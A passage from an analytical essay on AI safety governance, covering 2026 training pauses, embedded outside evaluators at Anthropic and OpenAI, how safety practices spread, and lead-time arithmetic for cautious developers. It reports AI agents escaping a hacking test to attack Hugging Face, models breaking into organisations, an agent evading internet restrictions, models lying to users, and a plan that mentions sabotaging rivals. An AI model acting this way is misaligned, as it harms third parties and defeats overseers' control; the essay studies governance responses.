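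The policy analyst Dean Ball considers the looseness of SB 53 a strength, because the technology changes too quickly for legislators to write good technical standards. Gallagher accepts this, but doesn't conclude that companies should write their own standards. In financial reporting, an expert non-profit body sets the accounting standards and a federal regulator oversees it. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government decides what outcomes it wants and licensed private bodies compete to develop the methods, but nobody has built such a body yet.

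### Pausing without a pledge

In July 2026, five months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, both leading developers had reason to pause. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

*Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Its safety policy was part of the reason. The policy requires safeguards during development for models that reach the Critical level for cyberattacks, and on 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach that level. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its tightened controls. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached the level, and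 two days later it began a limited release with the most dangerous abilities restricted. Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company halted hacking tests by outside partners and suspended its riskier training tasks for several weeks.

Both companies acted without waiting for rivals, stopped only part of their work, and decided for themselves when to resume. The pauses still lost the companies time against rivals, since two weeks is a fifth of the time for which OpenAI was the only company offering reasoning models. In September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering all other tool use by its most capable models.

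Not everyone was convinced that the industry needed to slow down together. Mark Zuckerberg implied in mid-September that it didn't, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, likewise said that companies shouldn't release a product if they aren't confident it's safe. President Trump also disagreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

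The summer's pauses partly support Zuckerberg and Huang, because companies did stop when something went wrong. But they stopped after the damage, and Hugging Face was not a customer that could have chosen a safer supplier. Huang's advice also concerns release, whereas the agents attacked Hugging Face during a test inside OpenAI.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders had tested models for years before these incidents. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let them examine early versions of its models before release. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating developers went further and shared their most capable internal models, including the unedited chains of thought, and private information about how they used and monitored those models. The developers decided which of the private information METR could publish.

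Outside reviewers could already contradict a company. In May, METR (2026) examined how Anthropic's February risk report dealt with the danger of AI speeding up AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was that Anthropic had relied on a small, loosely worded survey about how its models were used.

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with continuing access to its models and processes. On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting such evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI, including "employee-like access." Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published six days later, describes a plan for evaluators to observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and talk to staff. They could then check whether the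 company was keeping its safety commitments, which no outsider had been able to do for any of the policies described so far.

Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would lead the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the capacity to do it. On the same day, more than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what independence should mean. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that they wanted evaluators that are not owned or governed by a leading developer, do no other significant business with one, and accept no payment that depends on their findings.

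Accenture fits this description poorly. It had agreed with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude to corporate customers, and Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly, though it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government funds. METR funds its own work and accepts no money from AI companies or their executives, but David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Few people understand these models well enough to evaluate them, and many of them have worked with a developer or know people who do.

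On 29 September executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator," according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A company could satisfy that wording while giving an evaluator much less access than an employee has.

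The hardest negotiations were about publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control," and OpenAI had endorsed editorial independence. Yet as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic disputed that this described all of its talks, saying that evaluators it already knew would control their own conclusions but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose major redactions.

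By December 2026 two of the six signatories had announced embedded evaluators:

| Developer | Evaluators | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR, Accenture's Faculty, SecureBio | METR began with employee-like access in October |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce, Goodfire | A pilot, announced on 16 November, with a separate task for each |
| Google, Meta, SpaceXAI, Nvidia | None that they appear to have announced | The voluntary accord |

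Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's start as an evaluator and said the company was in early discussions with Hugging Face and others. METR has six people in Anthropic's offices, using company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

In November, Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* described how Google DeepMind relies on automated tests and specialist teams that attack its models. Google DeepMind and xAI have also agreed to let a US government centre test their models before release, according to CSIS. These agreements let outsiders examine the models but not the companies.

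OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the four organisations in its pilot. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own monitors missed. Transluce will examine the alignment tests OpenAI runs after training, and Goodfire will study how models work internally. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz therefore considers Goodfire's role closer to contract work than to oversight. He also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

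Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an employee said that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo might establish this from the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm what an employee said, Apollo may report the refusal.

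Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that this fell well short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

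The list matters more because OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers in October. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), one of them, Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed his account. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs are less likely to approach an assessor through a channel their employer can see.

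METR's work at Anthropic is the best example so far of what deep access can produce. In an eleven-week investigation that began before Amodei's pledge, METR studied private data and interviewed researchers. It found that scores on Anthropic's own index of capabilities had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders could not have found this from released models, because the result depended on several models that Anthropic had not released.

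In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative about the risk, so readers can't fully check the assessment. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made the work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would have shown other developers how to go faster. This is a better reason for removing evidence than embarrassment, but it would justify hiding almost anything important about how a company makes progress.

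In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold in the company's safety policy. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the stronger view of Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, that Anthropic seemed to have passed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. McCandlish promised a report on where the company stood. METR can publish its disagreement, but Anthropic decides whether a threshold in its policy has been crossed and what to do about it.

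## What separated the practices that spread from those that did not

All the leading developers now pretrain large language models, and nearly all train them further on human feedback and on problems with checkable answers. Far fewer can show that they keep graders away from a model's reasoning, or that they would stop work if their own safety policy required it. The table compares these five practices and counts time from the first adopter's publication or release.

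| | Large language models | RLHF | Reasoning models | Not grading the chain of thought | Written safety policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First adopter** | OpenAI, May 2020 (GPT-3) | OpenAI, September 2019 | OpenAI, September 2024 | OpenAI, by March 2025 | Anthropic, September 2023 |
| **Time to second** | At most 19 months | 30 months | 69 days | Unclear (Anthropic, with lapses) | 3 months |
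| **Time to fifth** | Under 2 years | 46 months | 130 days | No sign of a fifth | At most 17 months |
| **Benefit to the adopter** | One model for many tasks | Answers that customers prefer | Much better mathematics and code | A better chance of catching its own model cheating | Reputation |
| **Cost** | $12 million for the final run | About 2% more computation | About $300,000 for R1's training, then much longer answers | A few person-weeks of checks, and any short-run gain from grading | Little to write, but perhaps a pause later |
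| **Can outsiders see compliance?** | Yes | Mostly, from the answers | Yes | No | They can read the document but rarely check the conduct |
| **What others copied** | The method | The method, with their own rules for raters | The method, without OpenAI's safety training | The recommendation, in weaker words | The outline, often with weaker promises |
| **Who held out** | No leading developer | No leading developer | None of OpenAI's six main rivals | MiniMax and DeepSeek (whose R1 predates the recommendation); Google DeepMind and xAI had not said | DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign in Seoul |

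The speeds depend partly on the starting point chosen. If the spread of RLHF is measured from ChatGPT, Meta followed in eight months. If the spread of language models is measured from OpenAI's first GPT in 2018, Google followed with BERT in four months. Embedded evaluators are too new to include in the table, and only two developers appear to have announced them.

### Did the practice pay?

The obvious explanation is that developers adopt what makes them money. This fits the spread of reasoning models well, since customers accepted slow and expensive answers because the answers were better. It also helps explain why the rule against grading has spread so little. A developer that follows the rule may catch a cheating model sooner, but few customers would choose a chatbot for that reason.

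Profit explains the timing less well. By early 2022 OpenAI had shown that people greatly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, and that training it took very little extra computation. Google and Meta could have copied the method within months, yet they released their first chatbots trained this way in 2023, after ChatGPT. Profit also doesn't explain why twelve companies published policies that might one day stop them from selling a product. A company that never expected to reach the thresholds in its policy gave up little by publishing them, but it still needed a reason to do so.

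### What a demonstration can settle

GPT-3, ChatGPT and o1 each resolved a doubt that had discouraged investment. This explanation fits the long delays before a demonstration and the short delays after it better than an explanation based on profit.

DeepMind and Anthropic are exceptions, because both adopted RLHF before ChatGPT, through staff who already believed in it.

The rule against grading is harder to explain this way, because OpenAI's experiment on concealment was public too. DeepSeek had trained R1 before the experiment came out, so R1 is no evidence that developers ignored the result. But months later, neither Google DeepMind nor xAI had said whether it followed the rule, though either may. Rivals had publicly reacted to o1 within weeks. When a rival's model solves more problems, a developer knows what it will lose by waiting. The concealment experiment instead showed a harm that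 might come later, from a kind of training that may improve results now.

### What it took to copy

Tools and trained staff explain much of the difference in speed, since a rival needed far less of both to match o1 than to match GPT-3. But the rule against grading models' reasoning is the easiest of the five practices to copy, and it has spread least. Google could have built a GPT-3 in early 2020 and didn't. So ease of copying mostly determines how fast a developer can adopt a practice once it wants to. Tools also help a developer keep up a practice it has adopted. OpenAI didn't find out that graders had read its models' reasoning until it built an automatic check.

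### Pressure from outside

Outside pressure matters mainly for the written policies; no government or industry body asked anyone to build a reasoning model. Three developers had published a policy before governments gathered sixteen companies in Seoul in May 2024, and ten months later twelve had.

This kind of pressure works on what outsiders can see. A minister or a journalist could tell whether a company had published a policy, but not whether it would keep a promise to stop, so it is unsurprising that more companies published policies even as the promises in them weakened.

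Something similar has happened in safety research. In a pilot study, Navaie checked ten AI alignment papers for good scientific practice. Nine discussed their limitations substantively, which takes an author an afternoon. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to refute its central claim. With only ten papers and one coder, the true share with such a check could be as high as 28%, but such checks are unlikely to be common.

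Navaie's remedy is to choose at random which claims an outsider will verify, so that a laboratory can't steer the inspectors towards its best work. Suppose a company saves $c$ by only pretending to comply, an inspector looks with probability $q$, and the company loses $L$ if the inspector finds out. Pretending doesn't pay when

$$qL > c.$$

The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million, so even if every violation were caught, it would deter only shortcuts worth less than that. If inspectors looked at one case in ten, it would deter only those worth less than $100,000. A two-week pause in training probably costs a leading developer far more than $1 million, so most of the deterrence would have to come from damage to the company's reputation.

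Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose that developers report incidents, dangerous capabilities and safeguards to governments and to one another. Outside experts could verify the claims. Only developers that contributed would receive the others' reports, which would penalise abstaining without fines. They expect the extra scrutiny to push less cautious developers towards the practices of the more careful ones. The exchange gives developers a reason to join if they want to know what has gone wrong elsewhere, but the threat of exclusion is weak for careless developers because they want that information least.

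### Rogers and the trouble with prevention

The sociologist Everett Rogers spent decades studying why people take up some new ideas quickly and others slowly. TheoryHub's *Diffusion of Innovations* lists the five attributes he thought responsible:

- relative advantage, or whether people see the idea as better than what it replaces
- compatibility with their values, experience and needs
- complexity, which slows adoption
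- trialability, or how far they can experiment with it on a small scale
- observability, or how easily others can see the results

Reasoning models do well on all five criteria. They count as observable because anyone could see their results, even though OpenAI hid the method. GPT-3 itself was too expensive for a small trial, but the scaling laws made it possible to test the approach on smaller models.

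Rogers's theory also helps explain the slow spread of RLHF. *Diffusion and Adoption of Innovations* says that the advantage people perceive speeds adoption much more than objective advantage does. Many of Meta's researchers doubted reinforcement learning until they used it on Llama 2, even though the numbers that should have persuaded them had been public for more than a year.

The rule against grading is simple, fits existing training and is easy to try, but it fails on advantage and observability, which seem to have outweighed the rest. The list doesn't weight the attributes, so it is hard to use for predictions. A company can also try a written policy easily, but it can drop one easily too, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

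In *Diffusion of preventive innovations*, Rogers (2002) argues that people are slow to adopt measures that require acting now to avoid something bad later, partly because the reward is delayed. He was writing about preventing addiction, but most safety practices also fit this description.

The reward can also be nearly invisible when it comes. Suppose each of ten developers has a 2% chance of a serious accident in any year, and some practice would halve it. The chance that all ten get through five years without an accident is

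$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

if none of them adopts the practice, and

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$$

if all of them do. Five quiet years are therefore weak evidence that the practice works, since they happen more than a third of the time without it. The developers of o1 could show their improvement with a 15-question mathematics contest.

### Norms that reach a tipping point

Rogers's attributes mostly concern what the adopter gains from an idea. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) examines rules that governments adopt even when the benefit goes largely to other people. Campaigners first persuade a few governments. Once enough states have accepted the norm, rarely fewer than about a third, the others begin to follow quickly, because their leaders want approval at home and abroad and don't want to be the odd ones out. Eventually the norm becomes so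 ordinary that nobody argues about it. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to reach twenty countries, and about forty-eight more adopted it in the next twenty years.

Which states adopt a norm also matters. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm can't achieve its purpose without that state. In the campaign to ban landmines, support from France and Britain mattered more than support from a country that had never made or used them.

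The spread of written safety policies seems to have reached the middle stage of this process. Three of the sixteen companies in Seoul already had one, which is less than a third, but those three were among the most prominent developers, and many of the rest followed within a year. The norm hasn't reached the final stage, since Anthropic, the first company to adopt it, dropped the central promise of its policy 29 months later. Finnemore and Sikkink observe that written international rules help a norm spread by making clear what counts as a violation, but the Seoul commitment made clear only that a company should have a policy.

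The rule against grading is still at the persuasion stage. Its advocates have found platforms in a joint paper and an industry body, but three of them lost their positions at OpenAI. The theory does not apply to the three training methods, which spread without anyone feeling obliged to adopt them.

There are two reasons to apply the theory cautiously here. Finnemore and Sikkink admit that researchers can't explain why norms tip or predict when one will, and a tipping point that can only be found afterwards will fit almost any steeply rising curve. A third of ten companies is also very different from a third of sixty states, because one company changing its mind moves the total by ten percentage points.

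The other reason is that a norm can spread widely and still fail at its purpose. The landmine ban spread even though the United States refused to join the treaty, and it did some good because each country that gives up mines reduces the number laid. But a weakest-link practice, such as a safeguard against helping with biological weapons, can fail even if all but one developer adopts it.

### How encryption became the default on the web

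Website owners faced a similar choice a decade ago. Under HTTP, the web's original protocol, anyone on the network between a visitor and a site can read or alter the page. HTTPS encrypts the connection and lets the browser check that it has reached the right site. To use HTTPS, a site needs a certificate from a certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust.

Website certificates used to be expensive and hard to manage. Aas, Barnes and colleagues (2019) report in *Let's Encrypt* that in 2015 the five largest paid authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a single site. Administrators often took more than an hour to install a certificate, and in a 2013 study only 45% of certificates on servers were correctly configured. About a fifth expired before anyone renewed them.

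Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority that opened to the public in December 2015, made certificates free and automated the whole process. Its certificates last only 90 days, which strongly encourages site owners to automate renewal. In 2019, 2.2% of popular sites with its certificates were serving expired ones, compared with 3.9% of all HTTPS sites.

Hosting companies built Let's Encrypt into their services and switched it on for their customers, so Let's Encrypt didn't have to persuade every site owner. One of these companies, Unified Layer, hosted nearly 34 million, or 27%, of the publicly reachable names with a Let's Encrypt certificate.

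Browsers pressured websites to adopt HTTPS. According to Decipher's *Google Chrome to Enable HTTPS Default Browsing* (2025), Chrome began to label HTTP sites "Not Secure" in 2018 and to try HTTPS first for typed addresses in 2021. Earlier, browsers had marked HTTPS sites with a reassuring symbol, which visitors could mistake for approval of the site's contents. By some measures, more than half of phishing sites now use HTTPS. Readers could similarly mistake a published safety policy for evidence that a developer's AI systems are safe.

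According to Google's figures in *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025), HTTPS carried 30–45% of page visits in Chrome in 2015 and 95–99% by around 2020, after which the share hardly changed. In the Firefox data that Let's Encrypt uses, the worldwide share rose from below 30% to around 80% in about five years and then levelled off.

It is hard to tell how much free certificates and browser warnings each contributed to the spread of HTTPS, because they overlapped in time and the best account of the certificates comes from the people who issued them. Among consistently popular sites that used Let's Encrypt in 2019, three-quarters had previously had a certificate from another authority, so on those sites it often replaced existing encryption. Most of its other users were new to HTTPS. In *A Note from our Executive Director*, Aas (2025) says the organisation can't claim all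 the credit.

When only the last few percent of visits were still unencrypted, Thompson and colleagues contacted the companies responsible for the most of them. They found that switching wasn't especially hard for many of these companies, but nobody had paid attention to it. Often the insecure step was a redirect that visitors never saw. The accidental grading at OpenAI and Anthropic came from much the same inattention. Google planned to have Chrome ask permission before a first visit to any unencrypted public site, starting in October 2026.

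The main objection to the comparison is that encryption did not change the product, while some AI safety measures make the product worse or more expensive. A shop that switched to HTTPS sold the same goods at the same prices, and Aas and colleagues describe the effect on speed as negligible. But a model that refuses dangerous requests will also refuse some harmless ones, and a developer that keeps to an architecture with readable reasoning may fall behind one that doesn't.

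This objection is strong for those measures, but not for every measure. Keeping graders away from the reasoning or publishing the results of a monitorability test changes the product little or not at all. For practices like these, the more important difference is that AI has no equivalent of the browser. Chrome stood between almost every site and a large share of its visitors, and it could check each connection automatically. A large customer or a government buyer could refuse to deal with a developer that graded its models' reasoning, but it would have no way of knowing whether a developer did so.

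### What five cases can't settle

The table has only five cases, but the four explanations can be present or absent in sixteen combinations. The three practices that spread most fully are all training methods and the other two are rules about conduct, so any other difference between methods and rules would fit the table just as well.

The cases aren't independent either. Four began at OpenAI, and the fifth at a company that former OpenAI staff helped found. Reasoning models could spread in weeks partly because large language models had already spread.

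Much of the evidence comes from the developers. The dates are when companies announced something, which can be long after they did it. DeepMind, for example, kept Gopher private for a year. Outsiders also can't distinguish a developer that quietly follows the rule against grading from one that has never considered it.

The most serious problem is that failures are hard to see. Suppose companies had publicly demonstrated twenty methods and rivals had copied three. Someone who studied only those three would find a demonstration before every success and might conclude that demonstrations work, even though 17 of the 20 had not led rivals to copy the method. Testing this properly would require a list of methods that looked profitable, had a convincing demonstration and were easy to copy, but did not spread. Developers rarely publish such lists. MiniMax's move away from a form of attention that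 needs less compute is one of the few recorded examples, and outsiders noticed it because the company had already released a model that used it.

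## Whether adoption by one leading developer is enough

Some safety practices may never spread to every developer, so it matters how much good a practice does when only one leading developer follows it. Some people think a careful leader could protect everyone, and others think it would at least set an example. A third group thinks neither would help much while one careless company can cause a disaster. A 2026 essay went further, arguing that adoption by the careful developers alone could make a disaster more likely.

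### A careful leader that stays ahead

The most capable models are usually the first to become dangerous in a new way. If a careful company builds them, it meets each danger before its rivals do and has some time to deal with it. It can also use its models to protect other people. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a small example, in which partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software bugs before any public release.

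The most detailed plan for a careful leader is "Plan C" from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit known for a grim 2025 forecast. Plan C is a fallback, since the group would prefer to slow the whole field and delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* lists the plan's assumptions: a responsible company is 1 to 12 months ahead, and its leaders will accept major sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months.

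Under Plan C, the company keeps building until its models can take over AI research and safety research. It then stops raising their general abilities and uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy. Pausing earlier would be safer in some ways, but weaker models would help less with the safety work. Finally, the company hands the management of further development to the models, keeping some of its lead so that they can also proceed carefully.

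If the method for making AI trustworthy takes little extra time or money, the leader can give it away and expect rivals to use it. If it takes a lot, rivals in a hurry won't use it, and the plan lists three other possibilities: outracing them, getting governments to restrain them, or sabotaging them, which could go as far as taking over the world. Regulation is the least alarming of the three, but it requires a government to act, so adoption by one developer would not be enough. The claim that one careful leader can protect everyone is therefore most attractive when the safety tax, meaning this extra time and money, is low.

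A lead is also useless if nobody knows how to build a safe system with realistic resources. Vivek Hebbar distinguishes that situation from one in which safety requires less than 0.001% extra computation and hardly affects competition. A lead matters most between these extremes. In Hebbar's hopeful version of the middle case, the leader is far enough ahead to stay in front despite the delay from making its system safe, and it can take some decisive action to end the danger.

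The people who proposed Plan C write that misaligned AI taking over is "arguably the most likely outcome" even if a company follows the plan, because a few months is too little time. They expect real companies to behave less sensibly than the plan asks. They also discuss a leading company that stops, lets rivals overtake it, and offers its safety research to whoever gets ahead. They think this would show governments that the company was serious, but doubt that a chief executive would allow it.

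### How much caution a lead can pay for

Suppose the leader is $L$ months ahead, and $T$ months remain before models become dangerous enough for the lead to matter. A practice slows the leader by a fraction $t$. Over that period the leader makes $(1-t)T$ months of progress while its rival makes $T$, so the practice costs $tT$ months of lead. The leader stays in front if

$$t < \frac{L}{T}.$$

With 24 months left, a developer with a four-month lead can stay ahead under a tax of up to about 17%. With a lead of seven weeks, or 1.6 months, the limit is about 7%. If only 12 months remain, both limits double.

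A leader that follows Plan C can accept only a smaller slowdown, because it needs some of its lead for the pause. If it wants to keep two months of its four-month lead, the largest slowdown it can accept over 24 months falls from 17% to 8%.

Most of the practices described so far would fit within even the tighter limits. RLHF added about 2% to the computation for InstructGPT, and checking that graders can't see a model's reasoning takes a few person-weeks. One two-week pause in 24 months takes up about 2% of that time, but more than a quarter of a seven-week lead. An architecture that keeps reasoning readable might burden a developer far more, and nobody outside the companies knows how much.

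Rivals copy the leader, so their speed depends partly on the leader's, which the formula ignores. If half of a rival's progress comes from copying, slowing the leader by 10% also slows the rival by 5%, so the leader can accept twice the tax. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes an extreme case in which Chinese developers advance mostly by using leaked American models and methods. An early slowdown by the American companies would then barely reduce their lead.

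### What Epoch's figures measure

Lead time is how long the nearest rival would need to match the leader's present model. Of the two figures above, four months and seven weeks, neither measures exactly this. Both come from the research group Epoch AI and are based on its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks.

The four months is the average lag of the best open-weight models behind the best closed ones from January to late May 2026. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. A statistical tie therefore counts as catching up. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 points, and Epoch AI finds that the best score rises by 14 points a year, so at that rate closing the gap would take

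$$\frac{8}{14} \times 12 \approx 7 \text{ months}.$$

These gaps are a poor measure of the leader's lead, because its nearest rival is usually another company with closed models. OpenAI may be six months ahead of the best open-weight model but only a few weeks ahead of Anthropic or Google.

The estimated open-weight lag may be too short. Open developers seem to tune their models more aggressively for public benchmarks, and the leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks understated the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones.

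The seven-week figure is the median time a model stayed at the top of the index. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models, up to June 2026, after GPT-4, which had led for 352 days. Each lead runs from one record-setting release to the next, even if the same company made both. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days, until the company's o1 replaced it and led for another 98. OpenAI was ahead for 194 days, but this counts as two leads of about fourteen weeks each. Any improvement in the score also ends a lead, even if it is well within the margin of error.

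So the seven-week figure tends to understate how long a company stays on top. It also doesn't show how close the runner-up was, and a rival can be nearly level for months without taking first place. During o1's 98 days, DeepSeek released R1, which matched o1 at contest mathematics.

Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. This gap is closer to the lead that matters if American companies agree to slow down together.

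| Epoch's measure | Length | Largest tax it would cover over 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Median time a model stays on top | 7 weeks | 7% |
| Open-weight lag, counting ties | 4 months | 17% |
| Open-weight lag, strictly higher score | 6 months | 25% |
| Average Chinese lag behind American models | 7 months | 29% |

The first row is probably the safest guide for a single company planning how careful it can be. OpenAI had reasoning models to itself for only ten weeks, even though it had hidden the method.

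### An example for others to follow

A careful developer may still do a lot of good if it falls to second or third place. Once it has built a system safely and sold it, other companies can no longer claim that this is impractical. Its staff learn the methods and take them to new employers, as people from OpenAI did with RLHF. Lawmakers can also copy its practices, as they did when they wrote parts of the companies' safety policies into legislation.

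*A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* lists "successful-but-careful AI projects" as one of four main kinds of intervention, along with alignment research, standards and monitoring, and information security. It acknowledges that this kind is highly controversial and that many people worried about AI assume such projects do more harm than good.

*Have we already lost* observes that many of the safety policies that followed Anthropic's example never mention ending a deployment. A developer that adopts an expensive practice and then falls behind can also discourage its rivals from trying it, even though it has shown them that the practice is possible.

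Some people hope that customers will reward safer developers by choosing the more trustworthy product. Customers do benefit from an AI system that does what they want, whereas they gain little from, for example, a supplier's good environmental record. But in 2025 several companies sold models that blatantly lied to users, and many people switched to them anyway because they were more capable. Customers are even less likely to reject a model for a flaw they never see. A model that behaves well in daily use but would act against its developer in rare circumstances looks safe to them.

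### One careless developer

In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject relying on a company's good behaviour. They argue that if OpenAI shut down, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek or somebody else would destroy the world instead. In their view, Sam Altman couldn't shut OpenAI down anyway, because its investors might replace him. They want a global halt to the race for superintelligence, and they reject any plan that would fail if one chief executive refused to go along with it.

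Their conclusion depends on their belief that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, but a milder version can be held without that belief. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, concludes that coalitions are usually better placed to address AI risks than individual companies or countries. It adds that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to use them.

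How little one adopter achieves depends on where the danger lies. Suppose each of ten developers has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%.$$

If one developer removes its own risk entirely, the total falls only to 37%. Suppose instead that the leader's more powerful models carry a 30% risk and the other nine developers' models carry 1% each. The total is then about 36%, and the leader alone can cut it to 9% by removing its own risk.

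The second set of numbers is more favorable to the leader, but it describes a temporary situation, because the other nine developers' models will become as dangerous as the leader's used to be as they catch up. Both sides can therefore agree on the numbers and still disagree about what the leader could accomplish before that happens.

The AI Futures Project's preferred plan does not rely on a leader. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes this "Plan A" as a verified deal between the United States and China. It would forbid rapid, automated AI research and require developers to publish what their largest training centres do. It would also let companies in several countries reach similar levels of ability, so that no single project gets far ahead. Plan C depends on such a lead, which would be dangerous under Plan A.

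### How safety research could backfire

*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* takes its title from "P(doom)", slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Its argument has four premises:

1. Developers with more capable AI improve it faster than those with less capable AI.
2. Cautious developers improve their AI more slowly than reckless ones.
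3. Reckless developers are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without strong advocacy and policy work, cautious developers will adopt more of the safety measures that outside researchers recommend.

Suppose researchers show that a new safeguard is necessary, but no law requires it. Only the cautious developers adopt it, and it slows them down. The reckless developers pull ahead, attract more investment, and use their better models to help build the next ones, so the gap keeps widening until the cautious developers no longer matter.

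The essay compares this with a world that has little safety research or policy work. Cautious developers there still run their own tests, but the tests slow them less, and the gap stays small enough for a lucky breakthrough to put one of them in front. The best world has plenty of both research and policy, because new safeguards then slow everyone. The essay therefore recommends spending more on lobbying and policy, and taking the money from research if necessary.

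The argument is valid as far as it goes, but the premises give only directions, and the conclusion depends on amounts. Suppose a cautious and a reckless developer are equally likely to end up in front. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if the cautious one leads and 30% if the reckless one does, so the overall chance is 20%. New research then halves the cautious developer's risk to 5% but also slows it, so that the reckless developer leads with probability $q$. The overall risk is now

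$$0.05(1-q) + 0.30q,$$

which is more than 20% only if $q$ is above 0.6. So the research backfires if it raises the reckless developer's chance of leading from 50% to, say, 70%, and helps if it raises it to 55%. If the reckless developer also picks up a little of the research, enough to lower its own risk to 25%, the research backfires only when $q$ is above 0.75. The essay mentions this possibility and considers it unlikely for financial reasons. But RLHF reached companies that had shown little interest in AI risk, so some safety research plainly does spread that far.

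The first premise can also favour a cautious developer that is already ahead. If every month of lead makes a company 2% faster, a four-month lead makes it 8% faster. It could adopt a practice that slows it by 5% and still extend its lead. But if a reckless rival passed the cautious developer, the same effect would make it very hard for the developer to catch up.

### Does caution cost the lead?

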